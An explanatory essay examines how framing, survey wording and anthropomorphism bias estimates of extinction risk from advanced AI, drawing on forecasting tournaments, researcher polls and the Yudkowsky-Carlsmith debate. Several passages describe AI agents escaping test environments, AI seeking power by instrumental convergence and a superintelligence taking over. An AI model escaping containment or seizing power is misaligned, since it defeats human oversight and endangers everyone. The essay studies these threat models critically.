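# How human framing biases shape judgements about extinction risk from advanced AI

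## What counts as a framing bias in judgements about human extinction

A framing bias is a predictable error of judgement caused by how a question is worded, what comparison it invites, or what picture a person already has in mind. Psychologists have studied such errors since the 1970s, mostly with questions about money, health and games of chance. Several writers suspect that the same errors distort estimates of the probability that advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most important tasks) will kill every human being. People who know the technology well put that probability anywhere from practically zero to well above one in ten.

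The disagreement became a public quarrel in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he complained that both companies put beating their rivals ahead of safety. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both statements and called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Financial Express' *'AI could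 kill all humans'* (2026) pointed out that Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's. He later called the risk from present models low.

Others with comparable knowledge rejected the warning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind current AI, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the recent incidents of AI agents breaking out of test environments on the bad design of those environments. His co-winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are deeply concerned. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that many laboratory staff mean what they say, but he still dismissed extinction by 2030. He had never seen anyone explain carefully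 how a hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would kill literally everyone. These people disagree about engineering and strategy, and their disagreement is not in itself evidence that any of them is biased.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and lesser catastrophe

The estimates differ partly because they describe different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several under "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without specifying an outcome or a date. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected that superintelligence without better alignment would mean permanent loss of control,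 after which "most people could die", an outcome short of extinction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) supplied the standard vocabulary. It sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons is global but endurable, since humanity could eventually rebuild. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Bostrom also described "crunches", in which human life continues but its further development stops for good. If AI systems kept a human population alive but left it no say in anything, that would therefore be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction.

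Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole, and extinction by 2036 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100. Hubinger's figure therefore implies a p(doom) of more than 10%. Amodei's 25% does not imply any particular probability of extinction, and the two men could give these estimates without disagreeing.

### Heuristics, biases and frames

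*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes heuristics as mental shortcuts that quickly give good approximate answers in many cases and systematic errors, called biases, in others. One example is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite because words are easier to recall by their first letter. Because biases are systematic, guesses that scatter evenly around the truth are inaccurate but not biased. A biased guess can still be right by luck.

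A framing effect is a change in judgement that comes from presenting the same facts in different words. In the classic demonstration, published in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. 72% of the students chose A, the certain option.

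Another group read the same story with different options. Under programme C, 400 people would die; under programme D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Yet C is equivalent to A, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and D is equivalent to B. All four programmes save 200 people on average. LibreTexts' *Framing* gives the textbook explanation, which is that the wording shifts people's reference point. When they read "saved", they take 600 deaths as the baseline, so each survivor is a gain, and they prefer a certain gain. When they read "die", they take zero deaths as the baseline and will gamble to avoid a loss.

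There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this result to AI. First, the wordings are equivalent only if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200. Someone who reads it as "at least 200" faces a different choice and may answer differently without making an error. Second, the students received the probabilities and chose what to do about them, whereas someone judging extinction risk has to estimate the probability. Wording that affects choices may not affect these estimates, and only an experiment on forecasts can settle whether it does.

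"Frame" can also mean, more broadly, the default picture, comparison or story through which a person understands a question. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, used the word this way when he told Broad and Metz, for *AI could possibly end humanity* (2026), that "the discussion has a frame, and it is a very particular frame", one older than the rise of deep learning. Doubters use frames too, as when Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, compared an AI escaping a laboratory with a virus escaping one in the same article, and found the virus far more worrying. His comparison treats AI as something that escapes containment, and leaves out the systems that companies release on purpose. People also interpret probabilities through comparisons. Axios observed that in a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that it is intolerable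 when compared with an airliner's safety record.

Some frames come from being human. People tend to use their own mind as the model for all minds, picture problems with thousands of dimensions in only three, measure change against the length of a career or a life, and imagine the future as a story with characters. Any of these frames may work well enough for a given question. A frame is a bias when it pushes judgements in a predictable direction and evidence other than disagreement with the result shows that the push is a mistake.

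Yudkowsky suspected that the word "extinction" creates a framing bias. He wrote that people who would be horrified by a proposal to kill everyone in Britain will discuss the end of humanity with perfect calm, although the second event includes the first. He thought this was because people respond to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and "extinction of humanity" is a phrase from novels and philosophy books. He called the observation anecdotal, and the bias is plausible but isn't based on measurement.

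### Showing bias when nobody can check the answer

Psychologists usually establish a bias by comparing judgements with the truth, but they can't yet do this for judgements about extinction from AI. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, as the software engineer Jake Gold objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), and no established field has a record of predicting one. Waiting will not help much. If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity is still here in 2036, a forecaster who had put the chance of extinction by then at 1% will have given survival a probability of 0.99, and one who had said 10% will have given it 0.90. An observer who began by trusting both equally would end up trusting the first by only about 52 to 48.

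The long record of human survival is also weak evidence of safety. Bostrom pointed out that even if disasters sterilise nearly all planets like Earth, anyone alive to observe this will be on one of the exceptions. Learning that a danger was never real also doesn't show that the people who feared it were biased. Some scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because a probability depends on what people have reason to believe at the time.

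Researchers can nonetheless detect bias in three other ways. One is to put equivalent questions to similar people and look for answers that cannot all be right. The disease problem uses this method, as does a study Yudkowsky recounts of business students about to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, a second $13.90 for cover on the flights both ways, and a third $7.44 for cover on the entire trip. Cover for the entire trip includes the flight home, yet students would pay less than half as much for it. This method doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it is the best suited of the three to studying judgements about extinction, and estimates of extinction do change when researchers ask for odds instead of a percentage. However, it can show that answers conflict without showing which is wrong. The students may have offered too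 much for the flight home or too little for the entire trip.

Past forecasts with known outcomes offer a second way to detect bias, since they show which way a person or a profession tends to err. In an experiment that Yudkowsky also describes, Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Experts have done no better in some studies. Physicians in one study thought a group of patients were about 88% likely to have pneumonia, but fewer than 20% had it. Yudkowsky concluded from such results that when an expert calls something a million-to-one chance without actuarial data or a well-confirmed model, the real reliability is "probably more like 20 to 1", though he added that this is not an exact conversion. His conclusion applies equally to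 people who call extinction from AI practically impossible and people who call it practically certain, but it can't be used to correct an estimate of 10%.

The argument here depends on the errors people make on one kind of question carrying over to another. Bostrom warned that even firm evidence of bias in judgements about personal risks would support only careful inferences about existential risks. Resolved forecasts of AI progress are closer to the subject than phone-book trivia, but people can still check the answers to both, which they couldn't do after extinction.

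The remaining method is to set a problem whose answer anyone can calculate. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The experimenters would roll it 20 times, and a student would win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with a green added at the front. At any given starting point, the shorter sequence has a probability of 2/243, about 0.8%, and the longer one has two-thirds of that, about 0.5%. The longer sequence also cannot appear without the shorter one appearing inside it. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer sequence, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

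When the correct answer can be calculated, an experimenter can tell the direction and exact size of a person's error, and no one can attribute it to a difference of opinion. But no accepted model gives the probability that AI kills everyone, so experimenters can use calculation to test only parts of the judgement. For example, they can check whether a person's probability for extinction stays below their probability for existential catastrophe, or how sensibly people spend a budget on reducing risks whose sizes they know.

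### How writers chose their lists of biases

Few papers apply this psychology to extinction, and their criteria for selecting biases differ considerably. Bostrom (2002) reasoned that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, then people will overrate scenarios that make good stories and underrate dull ones, such as a sudden extinction with no heroes and no warning. He named this "good-story bias" and offered no experiment for it. He put a question mark in the title of his section on the subject and described the data on how people estimate risk as ambiguous: about three quarters of motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, which suggests complacency, but other studies found that the public overestimates common health risks, and one found the public roughly rational.

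Yudkowsky took the opposite course six years later and kept to errors that laboratory work had documented well, on the ground that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. Besides availability, his chapter covers:

- hindsight bias, which makes past events look more predictable than they were;
- neglect of "black swans", the rare events that do most of the damage;
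- the conjunction fallacy, rating a detailed scenario above a simpler one that contains it;
- confirmation bias, the search for evidence that fits what one already believes;
- anchoring, the pull of a number already in view;
- the affect heuristic, which lets a general good or bad feeling settle questions of fact;
- scope neglect, or concern that barely grows with the number of victims;
- overconfidence;
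- bystander apathy, the tendency to hold back when others are present and doing nothing.

The experiments behind the list concern floods, lawsuits, lakes and student theses. Yudkowsky applied their findings to extinction himself, and he often signalled that this was his own inference, writing for instance that people "may tend" to underestimate the risk of extinction because they have never experienced one.

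In the following decade, many well-known psychological findings failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments. So when the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival, he included only effects that had replicated well and had an obvious bearing on AI. He named the illusion of control, scope insensitivity, escalation of commitment to a failing project, the mere-exposure effect (a growing fondness for whatever is familiar) and optimism bias. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the material, fearing that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science to follow it, and Critch published it only years later. The evidence for these effects is strong; for mere exposure he could cite a meta-analysis of 208 experiments. But the list cannot show which way people err overall, because Critch was looking for reasons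 why developers might fail to notice that a system was dangerous. He left out errors of exaggerated fear because he did not think they were holding AI development back.

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) is the most recent and broadest survey. Researchers have named more than 200 biases, often under several names each, and have no agreed way of grouping them. Roy-Stang and Davies drew candidates from Yudkowsky's chapter, a commercial catalogue of biases, and papers on project and change management. They kept those that seemed to them relevant to alignment, and dropped any for which the evidence looked weak or they could think of no meaningful AI example. Their entries include the availability and representativeness heuristics, base rate neglect (giving too little weight to how often something normally happens), and the effects of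 hearing something first or last.

Many of these biases can push judgements in either direction. A film about killer robots may make AI seem more dangerous, and a cheerful film may make it seem safer. Whatever they have watched, people may also underrate the risk because they have no memory of an extinction. Roy-Stang and Davies nearly always write "may" or "could" because they were mostly proposing untested applications. They suggest experiments in their entries. For example, to test whether first impressions of AI carry undue weight, researchers could ask people where they first heard of advanced AI, where they heard of it most recently and what they came across in between. Participants would rate each encounter from negative to positive, and researchers would check whether the first and last ratings predict their present view better than the rest.

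## How the wording and format of a question change the answer

When 912 college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When researchers asked the same sample again in a different format, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Williams, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the graduates as largely from the UK and US. The institute wanted to compare ordinary people with the forecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), so it gave the graduates some of the same questions. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the risk of various global disasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the tournament's results.

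### Two answers from the same people

In the percentage format, the graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Both of their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that his first thought was whether the tournament had been worth the trouble.

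In the second round, the institute showed participants ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a given person in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk. The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

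The estimate for all causes started at 5%, or 1 in 20, and fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI started at 1 in 50 and fell by a factor of 600,000. Both drops are a little under six orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten.

The two sets of answers cannot both be right, but the lower ones are not necessarily better. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an asteroid has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If Ord is roughly right, the risk from asteroids alone makes 1 in 15 million about fifteen times too low for extinction from any cause, even before adding nuclear war, disease or AI.

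AI's share of the total changed much less. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in the first round and half of it in the second. This ratio is a crude measure, but it suggests that the graduates had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers, even though they had almost no sense of what probability to give it.

### Anchoring and other explanations

The usual explanation for the drop is anchoring on a number already in view. The *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* treats anchoring as one of three basic heuristics, along with availability and representativeness. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than this irrelevant number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate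 was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

In the XPT survey, the examples could have acted as anchors, since the median answers were not far below the odds of a newborn becoming president. The percentage format may also have anchored answers. Readers who discussed the institute's announcement pointed out that percentages in daily life mostly lie between 1 and 99, whereas "1 in N" odds tend to describe lottery wins and other rare events. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore say 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other, and mean the same thing. Karger gave the example of a New York Times interviewer who asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. By Karger's account, Khan answered that an optimist was bound to lean towards a low figure,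 and then said about 15%.

Some independent evidence suggests that percentages make risks sound small. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a 5% risk less threatening than a risk of 1 in 20, and 1 in 20 less threatening than 5 in 100. If so, someone who wants to express a faint worry would need to give a higher probability as a percentage than as odds. But this finding is about how people react to risks that someone else has stated, and it gives no reason to expect a shift by a factor of 600,000.

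Part of the gap may come from carelessness. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which estimates of very unlikely events drift upwards because there is almost no room to err downwards. If someone's considered view is one in a million, a hasty answer in percentages can't go below zero, but it can easily be 1% or 5%. With odds, the same person can write too many zeros as easily as too few. One reader made a similar point in a discussion of the institute's research plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, saying that people who mean 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, and that the opposite mistake is much rarer. Taking the median doesn't remove this kind of error if most people make it in the same direction.

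The survey's design cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because the institute replaced percentages with odds and added the examples at the same time. Separating the two effects would take four groups, covering each format with and without the examples, and the institute had only two of them. One reader of the announcement suggested instead showing some participants rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and others fairly common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five. If the first group gave tiny estimates and the second did not, the examples would be responsible. The same people were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answer was too high.

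A follow-up supports the view that the examples mattered. The institute surveyed the public again with a list that left out the rarest events, and Karger reported that several participants chose the lowest number still on it. He thought they might not understand small probabilities, or might be using the lowest number to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answers should be read only as "very low", not as specific probabilities.

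Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American will die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for fatal lightning strikes, Rodriguez reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and raised the guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is around 1 in 50,000. Karger expected examples to help most people this way, but said the institute did not yet know whether they do so on average.

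### Whether experts would shift as much

If the format had the same effect on specialists, their published estimates would be nearly useless as absolute numbers. As of September 2024, the institute had not tested the odds format on experts or superforecasters, and no one appears to have published such a test since.

One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's forecasters were less susceptible than the public because most of the experts had already formed a view on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic accepted this but replied that, with a gap of six orders of magnitude, even a smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 would fall from 0.38% and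 3% to about four and three in a million, respectively, and the two groups would nearly agree.

The tournament's materials partly support the critic. The briefing on AI that forecasters received listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. An expert who ended up near 5% may have been anchored by the list, but may also have reasonably treated it as evidence of what informed people think. However, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. They gave that answer as a percentage, so the format did not stop them from giving tiny numbers when they thought those were right. Their estimates are therefore unlikely to collapse as far as the public's did. This is weaker evidence about the AI experts, whose median for 2030 was 0.02%.

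Format does not always matter much. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes a trial in which people predicted the results of three studies in development economics. The researchers randomly varied the reference values, the units, whether people typed an answer or moved a slider, and the slider's range. The forecasts stayed broadly the same, though the slider's range had some effect. But these people were predicting the size of an effect, and a probability close to zero is harder to express.

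### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Smaller changes of wording also affect AI researchers' answers. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that each participant in one part of the survey received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, 10% for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and 5% for the probability that future AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

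Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. People might also use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. The second probability should therefore be no higher than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Describing how the disaster happens may have made it easier to imagine. But the means were closer, at about 19% for the second question and 16% for the first, so the medians may exaggerate the difference. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when fairly few people change their answers. None of the three versions gives a probability for extinction alone, because each also covers disempowerment, which people could survive.

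AI Impacts asked these questions to clarify an earlier one, in which researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Someone who thinks the worst outcome has a one-in-a-million chance would have to enter 0.0001% and make the other four add up to 99.9999%. Many will presumably round to zero or up to a whole number instead, and either choice changes their answer enormously in relative terms.

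Questions about dates have the same weakness. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reports an earlier survey in the series, describes two ways to ask for a date. A "fixed-probability" question asks for the year by which an event has, say, a 50% chance of having happened. A "fixed-years" question asks for the chance that it will have happened within, say, 25 years. A consistent forecaster's answers to both would fit a single curve of probability over time, but the respondents' answers did not. When asked in what year machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, respondents gave a median answer about 40 years away, but when asked how likely this was within 40 years, their median answer was only 30%. The team found similar effects in all its prediction questions and dealt with them by averaging the two versions. Averaging is a sensible compromise,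 but it can't show which version comes closer to what people believe. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI will come to have experiences, still gave respondents one version or the other.

Two descriptions of what looks like the same achievement produced a much larger gap. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The order of the questions might explain the difference. Researchers estimated a date for all occupations after considering particular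 jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, and that example may have stayed in their minds. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

The forecasts are now three years old, but the gap between them still shows how much wording matters. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for all tasks moved 13 years closer. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made about five times as much difference. This difference also matters for extinction estimates, because someone who expects such machines in 2047 has half a century of possible danger to consider before 2100, while someone who expects them in 2116 may see little danger this century.

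Some questions include a condition that people can easily drop when they repeat the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a talk and a discussion, 89 of them gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance that "unimpeded AI development" would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. Someone who accepts that figure but expects governments to step in could have a far lower overall p(doom). The audience had also chosen to attend, so the median cannot represent the views of students or the public.

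### Lists, ratings and blank spaces

Pollsters often ask which dangers could end humanity rather than asking for probabilities. They can offer a list (a closed question) or leave a blank space (an open question). Elsey and Moss (2024), of the research group Rethink Priorities, used the open form in *British public perception of existential risks*. They asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, then compared the answers with a YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list. The table shows both polls alongside others in which people judged AI as a cause of extinction.

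| What people had to do | Who answered | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Give a probability of extinction from AI before 2100 | US adults, Rethink Priorities | Median 15%; most common answer about 1% |
| Rate the chance within 50 years in words | US adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 46% chose "not at all likely" |
| Rate each of nine causes in words, with no date | US adults, YouGov, 2023 | 44% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely |
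| Choose the single most likely cause from a list | US adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | British adults, YouGov, 2023 | 17% chose AI |
| Write down three causes without a list | British adults, Elsey and Moss, 2024 | 9% named AI |

In polls from the same year, 44% of Americans said AI was likely to end the human race, but only 4% called it the main threat. Ratings probably exaggerate concern, because people can call every item on a list likely without having to choose between them. In the YouGov poll that produced the 44% figure, 36% said a worldwide inability to have children was likely to end the human race, and asteroids ranked above AI. 80,000 Hours considered several of the causes that people endorsed, including alien invasion, quite unlikely.

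Comparing the two British polls is more informative. People who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while those with a list chose about two on average, so most causes should score higher in the open poll. Climate change did, with 58% against 38% in the list poll, but AI scored lower, with 9% against 17%. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, which seeing it on a list would relieve. The polls were a year apart and used different samples, so the exact difference isn't reliable. Neither poll measured how probable people think any of these causes is.

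Open questions are useful for tracking change over time if the wording stays the same. In each of four surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory asked about 300 Americans to name their top three causes of human extinction. It counted "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a rise from 7% to 24%. The observatory calls its method rough because some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. It also tried asking for probabilities, and found that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as a danger at all.

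### What a single p(doom) figure can carry

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views and brought p(doom) figures of 10%, 20% and higher to a mass audience. Axios called these odds chilling if "taken at face value". When most members of the public give such a number, it is a mistake to take it at face value. A graduate who says 2% has shown only that 2% seemed to fit that question in that format, and might have said 1 in 30 million if the wording or format had been different.

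A specialist's figure usually comes with other evidence of what they believe. Evan Hubinger, for example, endorsed Coxon's warning when he gave his figure of more than 10%, and he has made a career of trying to prevent such a disaster. He clearly considers the danger serious, so it would be odd to suppose that he meant one in a million. But this evidence doesn't show whether his figure should be 5% or 20%, and the surveys of AI researchers suggest that a change of wording could produce a difference of that size.

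A group's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. Reports of the tournament can make forecasters seem to agree more than they did, because the statistical margins around the medians are narrow. For the superforecasters' median on extinction from all causes, the top of the 95% interval was only twice the bottom. That interval describes how much the median would vary if the institute repeated the exercise with similar people. Many forecasters round to the same few numbers, which keeps the median steady even when the rest disagree widely. In the AI Impacts survey, too, the median on two of the three extinction questions was 5%,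 but between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Comparisons between answers are more reliable than single figures. If two people answer the same question in the same format and one says 1% and the other 20%, the second is very probably more worried. If one person's answer to an unchanged question doubles in a year, they have probably changed their mind. Cost-benefit calculations, however, need a reliable single figure, because they multiply the probability by the number of lives at stake. In a world of eight billion people, the graduates' first answer about AI implies 160 million expected deaths, while their second implies about 270 deaths.

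## Judging AI by the human mind

Anyone estimating the risk of extinction from AI has to imagine how an advanced system would behave, and the only mind a person knows from the inside is a human one. This can lead to two errors. Anthropomorphism is attributing human motives, feelings or ways of thinking to something that may lack them, such as expecting a superintelligence to resent its makers. Anthropocentrism is treating the human case as the standard for what minds are, can do or must have. For example, someone who says that a machine cannot have goals because it has no feelings is assuming that all goals must come with feelings because human goals do.

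### Why people use themselves as the model

People predict one another largely by imagining themselves in the other person's place. To guess whether a colleague will mind a public correction, a person can imagine how it would feel to receive it. This works without a theory of how brains work, as long as the colleague's brain reacts in much the same way. The method is less reliable with other species. For example, many people take a chimpanzee's bared teeth for a smile, although the expression often signals fear.

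In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people can use their own minds to predict other people's because humans share a design. If a complex trait needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each gene independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 would have the full set. Natural selection would then have almost nothing to favour. Complex traits therefore evolve in small steps, each of which spreads to nearly everyone before another builds on it. People vary in how easily they become angry, but practically all of them have the machinery for anger. An AI doesn't inherit human genes, so there is no similar reason to expect it to have that machinery. Yudkowsky added that people anthropomorphise without meaning to, often even when they know better.

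According to *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, psychologists think people are more likely to see a humanlike mind in an artificial agent when they don't understand how it works inside, need to make sense of it in order to deal with it, or want company. A conversation with a chatbot can meet all three conditions. People also draw on past encounters, according to *How AI’s Self-Prolongation Influences People’s Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, so frequent use may reinforce the impression. The first condition applies even more to people forecasting superintelligence, since nobody knows how a system that doesn't exist yet would work inside.

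### How each error can raise or lower the estimate

The belief that a superintelligence would hate humanity raises estimates of extinction risk. In people, hatred usually follows injury, rivalry or humiliation, and an AI would need some comparable cause. But rejecting this belief should reassure only people whose fear depended on it. Yudkowsky, for example, feared an AI that feels nothing about people and kills them to use their atoms for something else.

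The belief that an AI would crave power also raises estimates of extinction risk. It is often a projection, because people enjoy status and control for their own sake. But one argument that an AI would seek power does not depend on human psychology. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, so a system that pursues such a goal has a reason to acquire them whether or not it enjoys having them. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Showing that someone expects an AI to seek power because they anthropomorphise it therefore does not show that they are wrong.

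Other projections of human traits onto AI lower estimates of extinction risk. Some people expect that anything clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to treat it kindly. They may be thinking of admirable people, whose learning and decency developed together as they grew up. An AI system could be excellent at working out how to reach a goal without ever questioning the goal. Some philosophers hold that any sufficiently rational being would discover moral truths and act on them. This view does not reflect a bias if a person reached it through argument, but it may if they simply find it natural.

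Anthropocentrism lowers people's estimates of extinction risk when they reason that an AI cannot want anything without being conscious. Consciousness may be necessary for wanting in the full human sense, which includes longing and disappointment, but the danger depends on what a system does. A chess program can give up its queen to force checkmate three moves later, and its opponent loses whether or not the program feels anything. "Want" can describe a feeling or a pattern of behaviour, and people are wrongly reassured when they assume that a system without the feeling cannot show the behaviour.

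### The dispute over how human-like AI is

Yudkowsky concluded that people should stop asking what they would do in an AI's place, because human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Bostrom illustrated the point with an intelligent alien, in a passage that Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) reprinted. The alien would have evolved, so it would probably have motives connected with food, injury, disease or offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent free riders. An AI need not care about any of these things, and could be less like a human than the alien.

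This argument against careless prediction applies equally to people who expect malice and people who expect kindness. It does not show that AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a further argument for that in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs it in three steps: current techniques produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training; such an AI most wants a world that humans would consider worthless; and a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

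Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, doubts the first step. Developers begin by training a language model on vast amounts of human writing, so it has to learn what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness" long before it becomes powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which rewarded humans for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. But evolution could not have made genetic fitness a goal for early humans, who had no concept of it, whereas AI developers can aim at concepts that a model already has. Carlsmith also notes that researchers who look inside current models often find representations that people can recognise, although they are more likely to notice and report the recognisable ones. It has also been fairly easy to train models to behave like decent human assistants, even in somewhat unfamiliar situations.

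None of this proves that a model's motives are human. A model can understand honesty perfectly without being motivated by it. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that fully understanding current systems would reveal very strange motives. He also says he got a creepy impression of an alien mind from some records of models' reasoning published by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research.

Carlsmith's main objection is to the inference that an AI with strange motives would be deadly. Strange motives guarantee odd behaviour in some situations, but not necessarily in one where the AI could seize power. Image classifiers are strange in this sense, because tiny changes to a picture that no person would notice can make them misidentify it. Yet they recognise most new pictures of cats correctly, which is enough for most uses. Carlsmith also imagines an AI that learned "schmonesty" instead of honesty,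 where the two concepts agree in every training case but differ in some others. Such an AI would be dangerous only if the concepts differed in a situation where it had a real chance to seize power, and if schmonesty then permitted the seizure.

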